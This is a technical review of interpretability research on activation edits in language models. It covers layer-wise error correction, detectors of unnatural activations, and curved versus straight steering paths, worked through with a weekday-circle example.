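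Error correction would explain this difference, but Heimersheim also suggests that GPT-2 may simply behave strangely when it starts from an unnatural activation. A second result was that the model is especially sensitive to changes toward another real activation. He later lost confidence in that result because much of the effect may have come from the choice of baseline.

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found similar stable regions in OLMo and Qwen2 models. The researchers blended the activations of two unrelated prompts after the first layer. As the second prompt's share increased, the output stayed close to that of the first prompt, changed suddenly, and then stayed close to that of the second. The change was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. Models with random weights responded almost linearly,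 so the architecture alone does not produce the stable regions; training does.

For some pairs of similar prompts, such as two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output of the smallest Qwen2 model changed steadily, with no sudden jump. Janiak and colleagues infer that the two activations lie in the same region. If so, the output still varies somewhat within that region, and a small difference between activations can affect it.

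Shinkle and Heimersheim, who traced the sudden steps in GPT-2 Large to the MLP blocks, also found that freezing the attention blocks made little difference and that the plateaus remained in a version of the model without normalisation. They followed the blended activation x through the layers by measuring its relative distance from the two originals, A and B:

d = ‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖)

This is 0 at A and 1 at B. The blends started at evenly spaced points between A and B but moved towards one or the other as they passed through the layers.

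If the layers are removing noise from features, they should suppress some changes more than others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared changes along likely feature directions, such as wealth and gender, with changes along mixtures of two. Let a and b be the amounts of the two directions in a change, each divided by the amount that takes the activation off its plateau when used alone. They fitted the edge of the plateau with the curve

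aᵖ + bᵖ = 1

An even mixture of two directions leaves the plateau at the same total size as either direction alone if p is 2, and at a larger size if p is above 2. In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.02 for random directions and 2.30 for likely feature directions, which means that an even mixture of likely feature directions had to be about 5 per cent larger than either alone. In five other models, p also stayed above 2 for likely feature directions.

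The effect is small but consistent. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus could reflect a general robustness learned in training, or a mechanism that returns activations to a natural surface without treating features separately. On the weekday circle, a mechanism that removes noise but preserves features might not undo an edit to the radius if the model uses the radius as a feature, for example to represent confidence. But a mechanism that returns activations to a natural surface would shrink a radius that was too large, whatever it represented.

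### Do artificial activations become more natural?

Finlayson and colleagues looked for signs of correction by passing whole circles of activations through a model's layers. These circles run through the full activation space and are unrelated to the weekday circle. Starting from an activation x, they chose a direction u at right angles to it and rotated x towards u:

γ(θ) = ‖x‖(x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

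Here x̂ is the direction of x, and u has length one. The original activation is at 0 degrees and its opposite is at 180. They measured how much each point's length grew in the next layers, and how fast the result moved as the angle changed. A low speed means the layers bring neighbouring activations closer together relative to other parts of the circle. They call a region a "basin" if growth or speed is lower there than in the regions around it.

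They repeated this with three kinds of artificial activation:

- **Norm-matched:** a random direction with a natural length.
- **Shuffled:** a vector that takes each entry from a different natural activation.
- **Gaussian:** a random vector from a normal distribution with the natural mean and covariance.

In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, natural activations usually lay in a basin of modest growth. Norm-matched vectors lay outside it. Shuffled and Gaussian vectors lay inside it, but they became shorter at many layers, whereas natural activations generally become longer. A vector can become shorter only if the layer adds something that points against it, which is unlikely by chance in thousands of dimensions.

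Finlayson and colleagues then inserted artificial activations at various layers of Llama and found that the activations' growth approached the natural rate after several layers. A norm-matched vector moved into a basin almost immediately. A shuffled vector eventually reached a small peak within its basin, as natural activations do. The researchers interpret these results as the model moving artificial activations into more natural regions.

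The evidence for this drift is good, but a growth rate is a single number, and two very different vectors can share it. Each layer also adds its own output to the activation, so after enough layers the total could look natural even if the original disturbance were still there. More importantly for edits, a random vector has no original state to return to, so the drift doesn't show that the model would restore Tuesday's usual radius after someone doubled it.

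A correction could also move an activation somewhere new. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found separate basins for refusing and complying with a request. Moving the activation of the response's first token into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request. They also steered English text towards Chinese by choosing a steering strength for each activation that placed it at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. On text from outside the tuning set, the model's top prediction was a non-Chinese token 6.6 per cent of the time, compared with 8.2 per cent for the best fixed strength. So the basins have some effect on the output. If the weekdays have their own basins, later layers might treat an edit near the centre of the circle as one particular day, even though the edited position doesn't favour any.

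Correction also has limits. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B with increasing strength and estimated how well the models could still produce a valid answer of any kind. This ability stayed near its maximum only under weak steering, then declined. They attribute the decline to activations moving away from an activation manifold. Their support for this is a fit to curves derived from that explanation, but other causes of gradual damage could fit too.

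### Layers also oppose each other in ordinary runs

A layer that reduces an edit may not be responding to anything unnatural. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream during ordinary processing. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions (average cosine about −0.2), while layers further apart did not. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's opposition changed roughly in proportion.

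They suggest that each layer writes candidate features and the next layer removes the inappropriate ones. Whatever the reason, some of what a layer writes normally disappears immediately, so an edit made there might shrink for the same reason.

This effect probably doesn't cause plateaus, at least in GPT-2. Patrawala and colleagues didn't find the effect in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, but other researchers found plateaus in two sizes of GPT-2 (Heimersheim and Mendel; Shinkle and Heimersheim). "Error correction" may therefore cover several mechanisms, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for another.

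### Did the readout ignore the radius, or did earlier layers correct it?

Suppose a model reads the weekday circle linearly, so that its margin is proportional to the radius, but each layer before the readout removes 20 per cent of any departure from the usual radius of 1. After n layers, a starting radius r has become

1 + 0.8ⁿ(r − 1)

The 20 per cent is only an illustration, but a gap of ten layers is realistic. Engels and colleagues edited layer 5 of Mistral in their sweep, and the model copies the day to the final position around layers 15 to 17.

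| Radius after the edit | Radius 5 layers later | Radius 10 layers later | Margin with correction | Margin without correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.356 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.377 | 0.377 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.11 | 0.417 | 0.753 |

Between the first row and the last, the margin increases fourfold without correction but only 17 per cent with it. A researcher could easily mistake the smaller increase for noise in an angle readout. They would be right that changing the radius at layer 5 has little effect on the answer, but wrong about what the readout uses. An edit closer to the readout would give a different result.

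To separate the two explanations, the researcher has to follow the edit through the layers. Run the same prompt with and without the edit, and let e be the difference between the two activations at one layer and e′ the difference at the next. The share of the edit that the layer has removed is

1 − (e · e′)/(e · e)

For example, if e = (1, 0) and e′ = (0.8, 0.1), the layer has removed 20 per cent of the difference along e. If the difference remains when the model reads the day and the margin hasn't changed, the readout probably ignores the radius. If the difference has mostly gone, the experiment hasn't tested the readout.

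Activations usually grow through the model, and each layer rescales its input before using it, so an edit can become weaker relative to the whole activation even if no layer removes any of it. Researchers should therefore record both the absolute size of e and its size relative to the whole activation. The model may also move the information into another direction, in which case the radius returns to normal but the edited value is still available to later layers. A probe that predicts the edited radius from the whole activation, tested on new prompts, could detect this.

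The best baseline is a natural difference in radius. The researcher could take two ordinary Tuesday activations with different radii and measure how quickly the layers reduce the difference. If the layers reduce an artificial difference of the same size equally quickly, the reduction is part of ordinary processing. If they reduce only the artificial difference, that would be better evidence of a response to unnatural states.

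The researcher can also repeat the edit at every layer up to the readout, as Gupta and colleagues did when they tested whether the weekday ring encodes the hour. If the margin changes only when the edit is repeated, the layers were probably correcting the single edit. But repeating the edit keeps the model in an unnatural state for longer, which makes hidden pathways more likely to affect the answer. A single edit at a later layer avoids the repetition, but it must still come before the model copies the day elsewhere.

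### Detectors based on mean and covariance

A common way to detect an unnatural activation is to measure its Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from the average in units of the natural variation in each direction. If μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix, the distance D is given by

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

This measure can miss unnatural points inside the weekday circle. The seven days lie at radius 1 and average to the centre, and the variance in each direction of the plane is 1/2, so a point at radius r has distance D = r√2. An ordinary day has a distance of 1.41. Doubling the radius increases the distance to 2.83, which looks suspicious, but halving the radius reduces it to 0.71, and moving to the centre reduces it to 0. The detector would rate the centre as the most typical point, although no weekday is there.

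Computing D² over the whole activation would also hide the larger radius. In 4,096 dimensions, the average D² of natural activations is 4,096. If they followed a normal distribution, D² would typically vary by about 90 from one activation to another, whereas doubling the radius of an ordinary day would add only 6.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) uses this distance to check patches in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The software flags patched activations that are far from natural ones, then labels them harmless if they have little effect on the score and pernicious if they have a large effect. This warning is useful, but a large effect may be what we would expect if the hypothesis is correct, and a patch with a small effect could still cause a change that appears only in another context. Nadaf calls the check a partial mitigation.

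### Detectors based on the model's response

Finlayson and colleagues' Gaussian vectors are hard for a Mahalanobis detector to catch because they were built to have the same mean and covariance as natural activations. Measuring how much a vector grows in the next layer separates them from natural activations much better. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random natural activation as more natural than a random artificial one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

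| Model | Growth, worst layer | Growth, best layer | Barrier between two activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.555 | 0.983 | 0.963 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.618 | 0.997 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.478 | 0.965 | 0.938 |

The best results show that natural activations have structure that their mean and covariance don't capture. But the detector's performance varies widely by layer, so a researcher would have to check that it works at the layer of the edit. The barrier test also needs a second activation, because it looks for a region of high speed between two activations. Such a region usually separates natural pairs but not artificial ones.

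The model's sensitivity to small changes at a single activation doesn't help distinguish natural activations from artificial ones. So a point far out on Tuesday's low-sensitivity spoke may be stable even if the model never produces it.

An artificial activation can also pass one test of naturalness and fail another. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built activations from the features of a sparse autoencoder. Some ways of combining the features made the activations behave more like real ones in a sensitivity test, but they still lacked plateaus like those around real activations.

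Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model on one billion activations. Adding noise to a steered activation and then using the model to remove the noise tends to make the activation more natural. In the Llama model with eight billion parameters, this produced more fluent text for the same strength of steering. How far the diffusion model moves an activation might also help detect unnatural activations, though Luo and colleagues use the model for repair. It processes one token's activation at a time, so it couldn't detect a natural vector in the wrong context. Their main numerical check on the diffusion model's samples, the Fréchet distance, compares only means and covariances, so Finlayson and colleagues' Gaussian vectors would also do well on it.

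We can't infer from these results how well a detector would recognise a doubled weekday radius, because that edit leaves nearly all of a natural activation unchanged. A direct test would compare ordinary Tuesday activations with versions at several radii, and with versions moved the same distance to another day's natural position. A good detector should flag the unusual radii but not the change of day.

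## What do edits confined to natural regions show, and what do they miss?

Edits that follow a curve fitted to natural activations usually change a model's output more smoothly than edits that cut straight across it. Curved edits work well to move a model between states it normally uses, but they can't test a property that doesn't vary along the curve. The abrupt changes that straight edits cause are weaker evidence of an artifact than they seem, because ordinary readouts can produce them.

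### Straight and curved paths between answers

Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar questions about months, letters and ages. They took the layer 28 activation at the last token, reduced it to 64 principal components, and averaged it over all prompts with the same correct answer. They fitted a smooth curve through these averages, which was their activation manifold. They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs, treating each output as a list of probabilities, with one for each possible answer and one for all other tokens combined.

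To steer from one answer to another, they moved the activation through 50 positions, either along the curve or along the straight line between the two averages. Along the curve, probability shifted from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday, but along the straight line it jumped between non-adjacent answers, which they call "teleportation". Near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single answer.

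They scored each path by how far its outputs departed from the output curve. The overlap between two sets of probabilities p and q is the sum of √(pᵢqᵢ), which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they share no possible outcomes. The departure at each of the 50 positions is −log of the overlap with the nearest point on the output curve, and the score is the sum of these departures. The table also shows how well two measures of distance between activations correlate with distance along the output curve.

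| Measure | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total departure, curved path | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Total departure, straight path | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Correlation, distance along the activation curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation, straight-line distance | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

The curved path did better than the straight one on every task, by a factor of about 2.8 on average. But for weekdays, both paths stayed close to the output curve for most of the way, since their scores correspond to a typical overlap of 98 per cent for the straight path and 99 per cent for the curved one. For ages, the overlaps were about 76 and 90 per cent.

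The score also favours uncertainty between neighbouring days. The output curve joins each day only to the days next to it, so an even split between Monday and Thursday counts as unnatural. That may suit calendar arithmetic, where the model's second choice is usually a neighbouring day. But a model could reasonably produce such a split after reading that a flight leaves "usually on Monday, sometimes on Thursday".

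The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because distance along a curve doesn't depend on its shape. If neighbouring ages are evenly spaced on both curves, the correlation will be close to 1 however the curves bend. For letters and ages, the researchers also supplied the order when they fitted the curves. The steering results are therefore better evidence that the activation curve matters.

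Those results are complicated by a second difference between the edits. The curved edits changed only the 64 components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while the straight edits replaced the whole activation. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) repeated the four tasks on the instruction-tuned version of the model and confined both paths to the 64 components. The difference between the paths' results nearly vanished. On that paper's scale, the departures for weekdays were 0.1014 for the straight path and 0.1011 for the curved one, and the straight path did slightly better on months and ages.

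Neither path steered the model well, so this doesn't show that the curve is irrelevant. A weekday was the most likely token at only 4 to 5 per cent of the positions on the weekday paths, and 29 per cent of those paths ended with the intended day ranked first. A better test would replace the whole activation on both paths in the original model, where steering worked.

### Working backwards from the output

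Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, choosing 20 target outputs along the output curve and searching for a path of activations that would produce them. The search began on the straight line, so any bend towards the activation curve had to come from matching the outputs. They used R², which is 1 for a perfect match, to measure how closely the resulting path followed the activation curve.

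| Path | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the search | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The search moved towards the activation curve, though only part of the way in the experiment on ages. But it could change only the first 32 components, and R² did not measure departures perpendicular to the directions in which the curve extends. In the experiments on months, letters and ages, the researchers also added a small penalty to stop the search from drifting towards activations with unusually large norms. They describe these activations as a "shortcut", which suggests that unnatural activations can also produce natural outputs, so a natural-looking output is not enough to show that the activation behind it was natural.

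They report a closer match in a small video model that predicts the movement of a car in a valley. The average distance from the activation curve was 2.22 for the straight line and 0.29 for the path found by the search. But the "output" here was a set of probabilities calculated from the activation's distance to points on that same curve, so matching them almost forces the activation back onto it. The decoded images are more independent evidence. In them, the car looked blurred or misplaced along the straight line and moved smoothly along the path found by the search.

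Another experiment shows that a natural region can depend on the prompt. The researchers assigned unrelated nouns to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave Llama a long random walk over the grid, written as a list of nouns. The activations came to form a surface that matched the grid. Steering along one coordinate of this surface changed the predicted position along one axis of the grid and had little effect along the other. The same positions on the surface would not have this meaning in a prompt without the walk.

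### Changing the mean without changing the spread

Edits along a straight line can also change something the researcher meant to leave alone. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one roughly matched the distribution. When the mean varied from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation stayed at 100, the activations lay along a curve.

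The researchers then moved last-layer activations from the average activation for a mean of 300 towards the average activation for a mean of 700. When they moved along the straight line, the predictions became much more spread out as their mean approached 500. When they moved along the curve, the standard deviation stayed closer to 100.

The widening is unlikely to come from a hidden pathway, because only the final normalisation and the matrix that produces the logits come after the last layer. In fact, a simple calculation suggests that the straight path should have worked. Ignoring the normalisation, the midpoint of two activations gives the average of their logits. For exact normal distributions with means of 300 and 700, the average logit for the number x is

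−[(x − 300)² + (x − 700)²] / (4 × 100²) = −(x − 500)² / (2 × 100²) − 2

This is a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, as intended. Normalisation doesn't obviously explain the difference either. The midpoint of two equally long vectors is shorter than either, so rescaling it would enlarge the logits and narrow the distribution.

A more likely cause is that the model's distributions have thicker tails than normal distributions. If the model assigns too much probability to 700 when the mean is 300, and to 300 when the mean is 700, averaging the logits produces a flatter distribution. The straight edit would then have an unwanted effect through the ordinary readout.

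The model's predictions also widen without any edit. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the list from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 after 1,000 numbers, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted spread increased and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The model's activations therefore leave the fixed-spread curve even when the input causes the change in mean. If the activations on the straight path resembled those after a real switch, it would be hard to call the path unnatural.

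We also can't always combine two natural changes. The researchers fitted a second curve to activations with different standard deviations, then added a shift along this curve to a shift along the curve for the mean. The results didn't match the real average activations for those combinations of mean and standard deviation. To change both, a researcher needs natural examples of the combination or has to accept that the edit may be off-distribution.

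### What do the jumps prove?

Some jumping is to be expected on a straight path even if the readout behaves perfectly normally. Consider the chord from Monday to Thursday on the ideal weekday circle. The two days are 154.3 degrees apart, so the chord is 1.950 long and passes 0.223 from the centre. With an angle readout, Tuesday and Wednesday together cover 51.4 degrees on each side of the chord's midpoint. The part of the chord on which one of them wins has length

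2 × 0.223 × tan 51.4° = 0.558

That is 29 per cent of the chord, compared with 67 per cent of the arc.

| Winning day | Share of the chord | Share of the arc |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 36% | 17% |
| Tuesday | 14% | 33% |
| Wednesday | 14% | 33% |
| Thursday | 36% | 17% |

With 50 evenly spaced positions on each path, Tuesday and Wednesday would each be the top answer at about 7 positions on the chord and 17 on the arc. Along the chord, the angle changes slowly near the ends and quickly near the middle, so the answer does too.

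A small bias can make a day disappear altogether. Take the linear readout with a bias of 0.2 towards Monday. At a fraction t of the way along the chord, the logits of the first three days are:

- **Monday:** 1.20 − 1.90t
- **Tuesday:** 0.62 − 0.85t
- **Wednesday:** −0.22 + 0.85t

Monday is the top answer until t is about 0.52, when Wednesday replaces it. Tuesday never becomes the top answer, although it would along the arc. The answer skips a day without any hidden pathway or abnormal response. Real activation curves are not perfect circles, so the exact proportions will differ. Even so, researchers should work out what each candidate readout predicts before treating a jump as evidence of damage.

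Sudden changes in the response don't show that an edit has left the curve, either. Gupta and colleagues' edits at layer 2 made the response jump in steps even when they followed a fitted ring, while edits at layer 28 gave a smoother response.

Probability on unrelated tokens needs another explanation. Under an angle readout, moving towards the centre shouldn't make a word such as "banana" more likely. A linear readout could, by lowering the weekday logits. Without a bias, the highest weekday logit falls from 1 at the ends of the chord to 0.2 at the midpoint. If the real logits are ten times as large, the highest weekday logit falls from 10 to 2, and an unrelated token with a steady logit of 3 would be more likely than any weekday near the middle.

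A hidden pathway could instead raise the unrelated token's logit directly. Probabilities don't distinguish these cases, because they always add up to 1, so the researcher should record the logits. If the weekday logits fall while the others stay about the same, the signal for the day has probably weakened. If the unrelated logits rise, the edit has had some further effect that needs investigating.

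### Training edits to stay close to natural activations

Researchers who have no curve to follow can add a penalty to the training loss instead. Grant and colleagues adapted one, the counterfactual latent loss, that can be used with distributed alignment search (DAS). The usual DAS loss depends only on the output, not on where the edited activation ends up. The penalty steers the search toward edits that resemble natural activations.

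Suppose a patch is meant to change "Two days from Monday is" into the corresponding state for Wednesday. The target is the average of natural activations in which the day is Wednesday and the duration is two days. If ĥ is the edited activation and h_CL is the target, the loss is

½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between them. For example, if ĥ = (3, 4) and h_CL = (4, 3), the squared distance is 2 and the cosine is 0.96, so the loss is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. A perfect match gives −0.5. The researcher multiplies this loss by a chosen weight and adds it to the usual DAS loss.

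Grant and colleagues first tried this in an existing DAS experiment on a seven-billion-parameter Llama-based model. With a small weight, the edits moved closer to natural activations and produced the intended output about as often as before, so at least some of the divergence was unnecessary for the edit to work.

They then tested a version that applies the loss only within the subspaces for the chosen variables and doesn't use the output. In a small artificial classification task, it reduced the distance between edited and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and both methods produced the intended class more than 99 per cent of the time. The new version also worked better when they found the subspaces using one group of classes and tested them on another.

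The penalty uses the average of natural activations as its target. In Grant and colleagues' own example of a hidden pathway, the average of class A doesn't count as class A, so an edit that matched the target perfectly would fail. The average is a reasonable target when natural activations form one compact cluster, but less so when they form a ring or several separate groups.

The method also needs natural activations with the desired combination of values. It can provide a target for Wednesday with a duration of two days, but not for Wednesday at twice the largest radius found in natural activations. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the modified version only in simple settings, and that it reduces both harmless and harmful divergence.

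### The costs of staying on the curve

The main limitation is that edits around the ideal circle, however many, can't distinguish the angle readout from the linear one, because a smooth transition from Monday to Thursday is compatible with both.

Staying on a fitted curve doesn't guarantee that an activation is natural. The curve may pass through activations that no text produces, as the arcs between the weekdays appear to do in Llama. It may also reflect noise in a small sample. Wurgaft and colleagues made their curves pass exactly through every average, so any noise in the averages became part of the curve. Their letters task had 48 prompts, or about two for each letter.

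The length of an output path alone can't show whether the path is faithful or takes unnecessary detours. On the ages task, Oozeer and colleagues found that curved steering sent the output along a path 8.1 units long, although two sets of probabilities can never be more than 1 unit apart on their scale. They interpret this as the curve overshooting natural variation. But the path visited 95 per cent of the ages between its endpoints, and a path that visits dozens of ages in order has to be long.

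The conclusions also depend on what the curve represents. Wurgaft and colleagues edited activations at the position where the model was about to answer, and they note that all their experiments changed the output directly instead of an intermediate step. Their results support a link between the shape of the answer's representation and the model's answers, but they don't show whether the model reached Thursday by rotating around a circle or by adding numbers.

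### Choosing an edit for the claim

Natural edits are the better test of claims about values that ordinary text produces. To test whether the weekday plane controls the answer, a researcher should move the activation from one day's usual position to another's, ideally using natural examples from similar prompts. Such an edit is less likely to activate hidden pathways. Fitting the curve to activations before looking at the edits' effects also limits the problem that Sutter and colleagues identified, in which a flexible search builds the desired computation into the map.

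Off-distribution edits are better when natural values don't separate the hypotheses, as with the radius of an ideal circle. They are also appropriate when the question is about the unnatural state itself. For example, someone who plans to steer a model by adding a large vector needs to know what that vector does, which a gentler edit along a curve can't show.

The controls should depend on the claim too. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that natural replacement values, random directions of the same length and a range of strengths test for different problems, and advises against applying them as a single checklist. For example, a random direction can show whether any disturbance of that size would change the answer, but not whether the successful edit used a natural pathway.

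A good experiment on the radius could begin with natural variation and then go beyond it. It could build on work by Wurgaft and colleagues, who grouped weekday questions for Llama 3.1 70B by the number of days to add, from 1–5 up to 16–20. Larger additions made the model less certain, and the groups formed circles arranged roughly like a cylinder. Steering around the circles for the first three groups kept the days in order, and the outputs were less certain for larger additions.

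A researcher could move an activation from Tuesday's position on one of these circles to Tuesday's position on another and measure the margin. The researcher could then change only the radius, first within its natural range and then outside it. If the natural move changes the margin but the radius edit doesn't, some other difference between the circles probably carries the confidence. If the margin depends on the radius in the same way inside and outside the natural range, the off-distribution result is more likely to reflect the ordinary readout. A sudden change at the edge of the range would be reason to look for a hidden pathway.

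To check the later computation, Liu and Chen record each later neuron's range of values on natural prompts with the same output, leaving out the most extreme 0.1 per cent at each end. They then repeat the edit while holding each of these neurons within its range, and measure the lost margin as a fraction of a typical natural margin. An edit that changes nothing in the later layers scores zero, while one that depends on a normally silent neuron should lose much of its effect.

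A radius edit could get a high score even without a hidden pathway, because doubling the radius may push the neurons that ordinarily encode the day of the week outside their normal range. Shrinking the radius could cause the same problem if those neurons normally take a narrow range of values for Tuesday. Using each neuron's range across all seven days would help when the radius shrinks, because the range for a neuron that is strongly active on Tuesday and weakly active on Friday would include the values in between. It would help less when the radius is doubled.
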